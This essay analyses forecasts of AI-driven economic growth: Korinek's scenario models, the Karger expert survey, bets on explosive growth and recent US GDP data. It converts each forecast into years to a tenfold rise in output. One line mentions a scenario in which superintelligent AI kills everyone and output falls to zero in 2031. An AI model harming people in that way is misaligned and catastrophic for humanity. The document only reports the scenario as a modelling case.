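Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), model the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and machines take over harder and harder ones. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years. Labour then no longer limits production, and output grows by 18 percent a year, which gives a tenfold rise in about 14 years. Wages fall by about 85 percent because people compete with machines that firms can keep building. In another version, at any given time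 some tasks are still too complex for machines, and growth never rises sharply.

A tenfold rise takes 14 years only if growth is 18 percent from the start. O'Neill and colleagues, who convert several predictions into paths for world output per person, assume that growth rises in a straight line from about 2 percent in 2026 to 18 percent in 2045. Output per person is 6.6 times its 2025 level in 2045 and reaches ten times that level in 2048, after 22 years. Korinek and Suh also have a scenario in which full automation takes only five years. With a similar straight-line rise in growth, the tenfold increase would take about 16 years. Shortening the transition by 15 years brings the tenfold increase forward by only six, because much of the growth on the slower path comes before automation is complete.

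Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder prediction in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that growth of 30 percent a year or more was possible by the end of the decade, and "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". With two doublings a year, output would rise tenfold in 20 months. Elsewhere in the essay he calls growth in the tens of percent plausible, so his rates differ by a factor of ten or more. Cunningham lists one other prediction of 30 percent growth, from Epoch AI's GATE model, but notes that its lead author, Ege Erdil, personally expects such growth to take longer.

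Moll and Imas attribute an even faster rate to Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. In a post that Elon Musk endorsed, Douglas advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, which would multiply output by about a thousand over the decade and produce a tenfold rise every 3.3 years. But the quotation doesn't specify how long each doubling takes. Two doublings during the 2030s would need growth of 15 percent a year, at which a tenfold rise takes 17 years. Three would need 23 percent, at which it takes 11 years. On the slower reading, Douglas's prediction matches the top of Amodei's range.

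### The scenarios on one scale

The table treats every growth boost with a stated end as a gain in the level of GDP and gives the number of years it saves. For the other predictions, it shows how long a tenfold rise would take if the predicted growth rate held, whether or not the author says it would.

| Kind | Source and date | Covers | Claim | How long it lasts | Effect on a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
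| Level gain | Acemoglu, 2024 | United States | GDP 0.9 to 1.6% higher | Gain builds up over 10 years | 6 to 9 months sooner |
| Level gain | Penn Wharton, 2025 | United States | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | Boost peaks in 2032, then fades | 9 months sooner, rising to 22 |
| Level gain | Wynne and Derr, 2025 | United States, per person | +0.3 points a year | 10 years | 19 months sooner |
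| Level gain | Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World | GDP 7% higher | Gain builds up over 10 years | 2 years sooner |
| Level gain | OECD, 2024 | United States, per worker | +0.4 to 0.9 points a year | 10 years | 2 to 4 years sooner |
| Level gain | Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | No single country | +0.68 to 1.3 points a year | 10 years | 3 to 6 years sooner |
| Level gain | Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | United States | GDP 1.6, 8.3 or 32% higher | Model stops at 2030 | 10 months, 4 years or 14 years sooner |
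| Lasting addition | Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | United States, per worker | 18% gain, then +1 point a year | Permanent | 87 years instead of 155 |
| Lasting addition | Ye and colleagues, 2026 | World, per person | 2.1% or 4.1% a year | To 2100 | 111 or 57 years |
| Lasting addition | Clark, on Conversations with Tyler | Not stated | 3 to 5% a year | Not stated | 78 to 47 years |
| Lasting addition | Moll and Imas, 2026 | Advanced economies | 4 to 5% a year | 10 to 15 years, then open | 59 to 47 years |
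| Fast growth | Amodei, 2026 | Not stated | 10 to 15% a year | Not stated | 24 to 16.5 years |
| Fast growth | Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Model economy | 18% a year | Permanent after a 20-year transition | 14 years |
| Fast growth | Douglas, 2026 | Not stated | "Economic doublings" | The 2030s | 17 years at two a decade, 3.3 at one a year |
| Explosive growth | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Not stated | 30% a year or more | From about 2030, no end given | 9 years or less |
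| Explosive growth | GATE, 2025 | World | 30% a year by 2035 | No end given | 9 years |

The largest level gain in the table shortens the time to a tenfold rise by 14 years, while a permanent rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent shortens it by 38. Economists who forecast a level gain and technologists who forecast a growth rate therefore disagree about how long AI's effect on growth lasts as well as how strong it is.

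They also have different kinds of AI in mind. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the gap to AGI, which AI researchers usually expect but few economists do. They point out that the low estimates cover only models about as capable as GPT-4, which was released in 2023. An estimate of what firms will do with such a model can be accurate and still be little help in predicting what they will do with AI that can run a laboratory or a company.

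### The Anthropic Institute's model

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues put these opposing views into a single model. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks and divide workers into two groups. AI can affect the tasks of cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff), who hold 62 percent of jobs, but not the tasks of other workers, such as electricians and builders.

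The effect on productivity follows from nearly the same multiplication that Acemoglu used. In the middle scenario, AI can help with 30 percent of the economy's work by 2030, people actually use it for 40 percent of that, and it lowers the cost of each task by 0.45 in logarithms. Labour earns 60 percent of income. The gain in TFP is then about

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or 3 percent. The other two scenarios change the inputs.

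| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in productivity on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
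| Gain in TFP | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in the capital stock | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Gain in GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

AI's reach, its use and the saving per task (in logarithms) are each only 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The formula multiplies the three, so the gain in TFP is almost 20 times as large. The modest scenario gives almost exactly Acemoglu's TFP gain, but by 2030 instead of after ten years.

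GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because firms need computers and other equipment to do the work that people used to do. The size of the gain depends on how quickly investors can supply that capital. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return it earns before depreciation, and GDP gains 32 percent. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent, the gain would be 21 percent, and if investors supplied any amount at an unchanged return, it would be 43 percent. The smaller gain would bring a tenfold rise in GDP forward by 10 years and the larger one by 18. Korinek and colleagues chose the fairly high figure of 3 percent because companies can build data centres within a year or two and finance them from all over the world.

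Unemployment among displaced workers also reduces output. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 12 percent overall and 18 percent among cognitive workers because changing occupation takes time, and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. If cognitive wages fell fast enough to keep nearly everyone employed, GDP would be 37 percent higher, but those wages would be 42 percent lower.

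New ideas contribute very little by 2030. In the model, AI does not change research's share of GDP, so a larger economy does more research, but physical tasks slow that research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been. The model captures the self-reinforcing loop in which AI research makes better AI only through the productivity gains that its authors assume at the start. They consider their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound.

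### Why the model gives no date

In the extreme scenario, US output at the start of 2030 is 40 percent above its mid-2026 level and growing by 16.6 percent a year. Output would reach ten times its mid-2026 level in late 2042 if that rate held, but not until about 2129 if growth fell back to 2 percent in 2030. The model provides no basis for choosing between these dates.

The fast growth in 2030 comes from AI quickly taking over cognitive work. AI's share of all work rises from about 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent three and a half years later. That share cannot go above 62 percent, the share of work that is cognitive, so the economy would soon use up this source of growth. To keep growing at the same rate, the economy would need robots to take over physical work, or much faster research. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

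The model's equations imply a limit on how much cognitive automation could raise output. Suppose that AI made all cognitive work free, investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, and every displaced worker found a job in the other group. With the model's elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, output would rise by a factor of (1/0.376)², or about seven. Reaching a tenfold rise would then take another 17 or 18 years of ordinary 2 percent growth. In practice the gain would be smaller, because AI's work costs money and some displaced workers could not do the other group's jobs.

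Remarks by Anthropic's Clark in October 2026 show how a scenario can turn into a forecast. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reported from the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok that one of Anthropic's internal models forecast that AI could expand US output from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. Clark conceded the number "sounds very outlandish" but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve.

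The figure matches the extreme scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, gives US GDP in 2030 as $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion in the three scenarios, all at 2025 prices. Without AI, the model puts GDP at about $33.5 trillion, so AI accounts for about $11 trillion of the extreme scenario's total. In that scenario, the whole increase in GDP since mid-2026 is about 15 percent of a tenfold rise on a logarithmic scale.

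Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so this outcome is not a forecast. It would require both better technology and people using AI for 60 percent of the work it could affect. A month earlier, Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) had placed Clark somewhere in the middle of the debate. Clark expected AI to keep improving very fast but thought spreading it through the economy would be harder.

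Some economists who reviewed a draft told Anthropic that the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. That last criticism matters most for a tenfold rise, because faster progress could keep growth high after AI had taken over most cognitive work.

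### When fast growth ends

A study that covers decades needs an assumption about what happens after growth speeds up. The table shows how much that assumption matters for an economy that grows fast for a fixed period and then returns to 2 percent a year.

| Growth in the fast period | Tenfold rise if it lasts 5 years | If it lasts 10 years | If it lasts 20 years | If it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
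| 10% | 97 years | 78 years | 40 years | 24 years |
| 15% | 86 years | 56 years | 16.5 years | 16.5 years |
| 18% | 79 years | 43 years | 14 years | 14 years |
| 30% | 55 years | 9 years | 9 years | 9 years |

A decade of 10 percent growth, which would be extraordinary for a frontier economy, leads to a tenfold rise in real GDP by the same date as steady growth of 3 percent. Under Amodei's prediction, the tenfold rise could therefore take less than 20 years or more than 90, depending on how long the fast growth lasts.

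O'Neill and colleagues make this choice separately for each prediction. For Aschenbrenner's, they assume growth of 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent a year indefinitely from 2028. World output per person reaches ten times its 2025 level in early 2036 and about 490 times by the end of 2050, where their chart stops. They also keep growth at 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's scenario once it reaches that rate. In a fifth scenario, superintelligent AI kills everyone, and output drops to zero in 2031.

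The scenarios are inconsistent about how long the two small gains last. The boost from Goldman Sachs's forecast lasts ten years, after which growth returns to its long-run trend of 2.07 percent. Acemoglu's estimate also covers ten years, but it becomes a permanent increase of 0.12 percentage points in annual growth. The difference is barely visible on the chart, because the permanent boost raises output in 2050 by about 3 percent instead of 1.25 percent. But it shortens the time to a tenfold rise by six years, while a ten-year boost would shorten it by seven months.

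Ye and colleagues base their lower and upper bounds for growth on earlier technologies, so growth never approaches 10 percent, but the higher rate on either path lasts to the end of the century. Even if output per person grew at the upper bound of 4.1 percent every year from 2025 to 2100, it would rise only about 20-fold, far less than on Aschenbrenner's path by 2050.

They describe the faster path as explosive and consistent with past industrial revolutions. It falls far short of the usual definition of explosive growth, and whether it is consistent with history depends on the measure. The path more than doubles the growth rate, whereas on Cotra's figures the Industrial Revolution raised growth in total world output tenfold. However, AI adds 2.3 percentage points to growth, compared with only about 0.9 for the Industrial Revolution. A modeller who used the tenfold increase as the precedent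 would have set the upper bound at nearly 20 percent a year.

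## What economists, forecasters and bettors expect

Growth scenarios often don't include probabilities. Surveys and bets show how likely people think fast growth is, and bettors risk money on their estimates.

### The Karger survey

The most detailed evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those who did not. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for interest in AI, and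 people willing to spend eight hours on such a survey may be more interested in AI than those who did not take part.

Respondents judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
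| Moderate | Do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, wash dishes as fast as people, and drive anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Outperform people at most mental and physical tasks, finish years of research in months or days, and help in any home or factory | 14% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not businesses use it. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

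Each respondent then forecast US growth, first across all possible futures and then within each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts for average yearly growth in 2045–2049 and how long a tenfold rise would take at that rate. Karger and colleagues combine the two groups of AI experts.

| Group | Growth, all futures | Time to a tenfold rise | Growth, rapid scenario | Time to a tenfold rise |
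|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 93 years | 3.5% | 67 years |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 78 years | 5.3% | 45 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 93 years | 4.0% | 59 years |
| General public | 2.8% | 83 years | 4.5% | 52 years |

In the rapid scenario, the economists expect US GDP to reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, about 2.3 times its 2025 level. That is 25 percent more than their overall forecast of $43.7 trillion, which is about 1.9 times the 2025 level. Growth of 3.5 percent a year would be fast for a rich country today, but the US economy grew by an average of 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, and last had a ten-year period above 3.5 percent in 1992–2001.

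Even the overall forecast of 2.5 percent is optimistic compared with two other long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues cite. Those forecasts are 1.3 and 1.6 percent, at which a tenfold rise would take 178 and 145 years. The median economist therefore already expects something, perhaps AI, to offset much of the slowing effect of an ageing population.

The economists were much less sure about growth in the rapid scenario. Each gave a low figure, with a 10 percent chance that growth would be lower, and a high figure, with a 10 percent chance that it would be higher. For 2045–2049, the median low figure was 1 percent and the median high figure was 7 percent. At those rates, a tenfold rise would take 231 and 34 years respectively. AI experts' median high figure was 9.3 percent. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the answers into a single distribution, so the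 pooled results don't reflect the much faster growth that some experts forecast.

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and falling immigration. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. If output per worker stayed on the same path, that fall alone would cut yearly growth by about half a percentage point.

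### What the experts disagree about

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they expect different AI or different effects from the same AI. Karger and colleagues separated these reasons by asking experts for the probability of each AI scenario and for their growth forecast within it. They found that the experts' long-run disagreement was mostly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. Cunningham had argued the opposite after comparing published predictions.

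In the survey, the middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a 7 to 20 percent chance. If rapid progress adds a little over one percentage point to growth, moving from 7 to 20 percent raises the overall forecast by only about 0.15 points. But if two economists both give the scenario a 14 percent chance, and one expects 2 percent growth in it while the other expects 7 percent, their overall forecasts differ by 0.7 points.

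The finding probably understates disagreement about AI itself. The scenarios specify AI's capabilities only for 2030, so forecasts for 2050 also depend on what each respondent expects AI to be able to do by then. Two economists who agree completely about economics could give very different forecasts if one expects AI progress to stall in 2031 and the other expects it to continue.

### AI progress since the survey

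AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed in February 2026. Models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The slow scenario, in which AI writes good literature reviews, already seems to understate what AI can do in research. But the rapid scenario also requires cheap, reliable robots, so progress in mathematics and software isn't enough to show that the world is heading for it.

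If an economist ruled out the slow scenario and kept the relative probabilities of the other two the same, the probability of the rapid scenario would rise from 14 to 23 percent. The median growth forecast for the moderate scenario lies between the overall median of 2.5 percent and the rapid scenario's 3.5 percent. If we treat these medians as averages, the new overall forecast would be between about 2.7 and 3.5 percent, and a tenfold rise would take 67 to 85 years instead of 93.

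Progress in AI should therefore raise the forecasts somewhat. But even if the median economist were certain of the rapid scenario, they would forecast only 3.5 percent growth. To forecast double-digit growth, they would also have to change their mind about how such AI affects the economy.

Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* agreed that AI could add most to growth by speeding up research and development, according to a summary of the study. AI has also produced some of its most striking recent results in research. However, proofs and algorithms do not make houses or operations cheaper by themselves, and the long delays that economists worry about begin only once there is a technology for businesses to adopt.

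### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 five people bet on whether US real GDP per person would rise by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, bet $10,000 that it would, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each bet $25,000 on the same outcome. Against them, Benjamin Moll, the economist who wrote with Imas about double-digit growth, bet $40,000 and Andrew Ho bet $200,000.

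Each dollar bet on fast growth wins four dollars if that growth happens. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent, because one win then offsets four losses. Presumably MacAskill's side thinks the probability is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. The 20 percent figure comes from odds that both sides accepted, so it need not be anyone's actual estimate.

The stakes rise with consumer prices but not with incomes. If the fast-growth side wins, many people will be much richer, and an extra $25,000 will probably matter less to them than it does now. Someone betting only for personal gain might therefore want better than a 20 percent chance of winning before taking that side. This applies differently to MacAskill, because Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

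The survey results favour Moll's side. Economists give the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance by 2030. Even an economist who was sure that such AI would bring 15 percent growth by 2033 would therefore put the chance of that growth below 20 percent, unless they also expected the AI to arrive in the three years after 2030. The median economist's high estimate for growth in the rapid scenario is only 5.5 percent a year in 2025–2029. That is a five-year average, though, and one exceptional year would be enough for Moll to lose the bet.

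Under the bet's terms, each quarter's output per person must be at least 15 percent above the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. This excludes recoveries from a slump, as does Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. The terms also count only humans as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

A single year of 15 percent growth would complete only 6 percent of a tenfold rise on a logarithmic scale. If growth then returned to 2 percent, output per person would take 110 years in all to rise tenfold, instead of 116. During the American war boom, output per person rose by more than 15 percent in 1942, from what was already a record level. That year would have met the bet's condition, but the boom was over within a few years.

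The side betting on fast growth could also lose the bet while output per person was on course to rise tenfold quickly. Growth of 14 percent every year would never meet the bet's condition, but it would multiply output per person by ten in less than 18 years.

### Barnett's bets on 30 percent growth

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has bet the economist Bryan Caplan that the world economy will grow explosively, as Caplan describes in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, gross world product in any year exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak. Caplan would then pay him the value at that time of $2,000 invested in July 2023 in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Otherwise Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 invested at the same time. They tied the payments to shares because $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett were right.

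Barnett had already made a similar bet with another forecaster at the same odds, $1,000 against $4,000 in an index fund. In that bet, Barnett also wins if world energy consumption exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak. This condition would capture a physical boom that a chained index of real output did not show.

Barnett's argument relies on feedback loops in which AI workers multiply much faster than people and also improve their own technology. Barnett expects physical bottlenecks to stop the acceleration eventually, but perhaps only once growth is very fast.

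Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks hold back even the best technology. He considers politics the worst of them, because builders in many places may wait a decade for permits, and he thinks no AI could ever be persuasive enough to change regulators' minds. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" under such rules, but the bet requires a rise of only 30 percent. Permit delays would still matter for a tenfold rise, which takes less than nine years at 30 percent annual growth. A factory that waited ten years for its permits would open too late to contribute. A country that approved such projects quickly could avoid that delay.

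Both of Barnett's bets have the same four-to-one odds as the bet on US growth, and so the same break-even probability of 20 percent. This agreement is only weak evidence that 20 percent is about right, because the bets have different thresholds, dates and areas, and four to one may be a convenient round number. A handful of people who already held strong views agreed to these odds, whereas prices in a large market reflect many traders' information.

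### US growth in 2026

The latest official figures show good growth, but far from explosive growth. US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, and output rose by about 1.1 percent in the quarter itself.

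If growth stayed at 4.3 percent, real GDP would take 55 years to rise tenfold. But a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows annual rates of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. At the fourth-quarter rate, a tenfold rise would take more than 1,100 years. Growth over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.2 percent, and at that rate it would take 106 years.

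First estimates can also be misleading. The agency initially put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent and raised it by 0.9 percentage points a month later. A revision of that size to one quarter's annual rate changes the level of GDP by only about 0.2 percent, so it would rarely affect the bet on 15 percent growth. Still, if a release shows a rise of between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the terms require the bettors to wait for the third official estimate.

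Investment in AI is already adding to growth, but by less than companies spend on it. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on the first estimate, the economist James Hamilton notes that much of the spending went on imported goods. GDP counts only domestic production, so a data centre full of foreign-made chips adds much less to US output than it costs. Hamilton also found that the biggest change from the previous quarter came from businesses' growing stocks of unsold goods. Neither the investment nor the growth in stocks is evidence that AI has made other work more productive.

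Output per hour of work rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019. A tenfold rise in output per hour would take 101 years at the more recent rate and 155 years at the earlier one.

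This is a clear improvement, but AI can explain only part of it. The period since 2019 includes three years before chatbots came into wide use, and the earlier period includes the slow recovery from the financial crisis. The new rate is also close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour was slightly lower than a year earlier.

### Forecasts for 2027

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, expects little change in economic growth. In March and June 2026 its policymakers' median forecast for growth in 2027 was 2.3 percent, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网, 2026). In September the median rose to 2.4 percent, with individual forecasts from 2 to 2.9 percent. At 2.4 percent a year, real GDP would take 97 years to rise tenfold. The Fed's chairman called productivity growth "strong" at his September press conference (Warsh, 2026), but the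 policymakers expected it to add little to growth in 2027.

Elon Musk is more optimistic. The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026) quotes his post saying that AI "could double US GDP growth to 4%" in 2027, "maybe even more". Musk did not explain the figure. If growth stayed at 4 percent, a tenfold rise would take 59 years rather than 116 at 2 percent. A single year of 4 percent growth in place of 2 percent would bring the tenfold rise forward by about one year.

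Musk has also guessed that AI could make the world economy 20 to 30 percent larger. If that were a one-off gain on top of 3 percent growth, it would bring the tenfold rise forward by six to nine years.

In May, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett went further and forecast 5 percent growth for 2027. *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* (Chinn, 2026) compared several forecasts with the official figures available in August and found that output was following the average forecast from an April Wall Street Journal survey of economists. This is little evidence for or against Hassett's forecast, since 2027 had not begun.

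### What a few years of data can show

How soon official figures could settle these disagreements depends on the size of the difference in growth. Suppose that yearly US growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of two percentage points, roughly its post-war record, and that good and bad years come independently. The average over n years then has a standard error of 2/√n. A difference of d percentage points from the old trend becomes clear when it is about twice the standard error, which takes

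n = (4/d)² years

| Growth rates to tell apart | Difference | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% and 2.2% (Wynne and Derr's two paths) | 0.3 points | about 180 |
| 2.5% and 3.5% (economists' overall and rapid-scenario medians) | 1 point | 16 |
| 2% and 4% (Musk's forecast) | 2 points | 4 |
| 2% and 15% (the 2033 bet) | 13 points | 1 |

GDP figures alone could therefore never confirm the Dallas Fed's AI path, because its ten-year boost would end long before it could be distinguished from ordinary variation. Economists might detect such an effect much sooner by studying individual firms and industries. Growth of 4 percent in 2027 would not show that Musk was right about AI either, since an ordinary boom could produce it.

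Growth that accelerates gradually takes a few years to notice. If it started at 2 percent and rose by one percentage point a year, the average growth rate would stand out in the fifth year.

Data up to 2030 will test the fastest near-term scenarios. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US output at the start of 2030 is 40 percent above its mid-2026 level, compared with about 7 percent under ordinary growth. That difference is larger than any plausible revision to the data. Ordinary growth until then would also be strong evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction of 30 percent a year by the end of the decade. It would be much weaker evidence about Barnett's bets, which run until 2043, because AI capable of replacing most workers might arrive in the 2030s.

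Even a clear acceleration in growth would leave the date of a tenfold rise in real GDP uncertain. Seven years of 4 percent growth, from 2027 to 2033, would be enough to show that US growth had risen above 2 percent, but not whether the faster growth would last. A tenfold rise that began in 2027 would take 59 years if growth stayed at 4 percent, but 109 years if it fell back to 2 percent after 2033.
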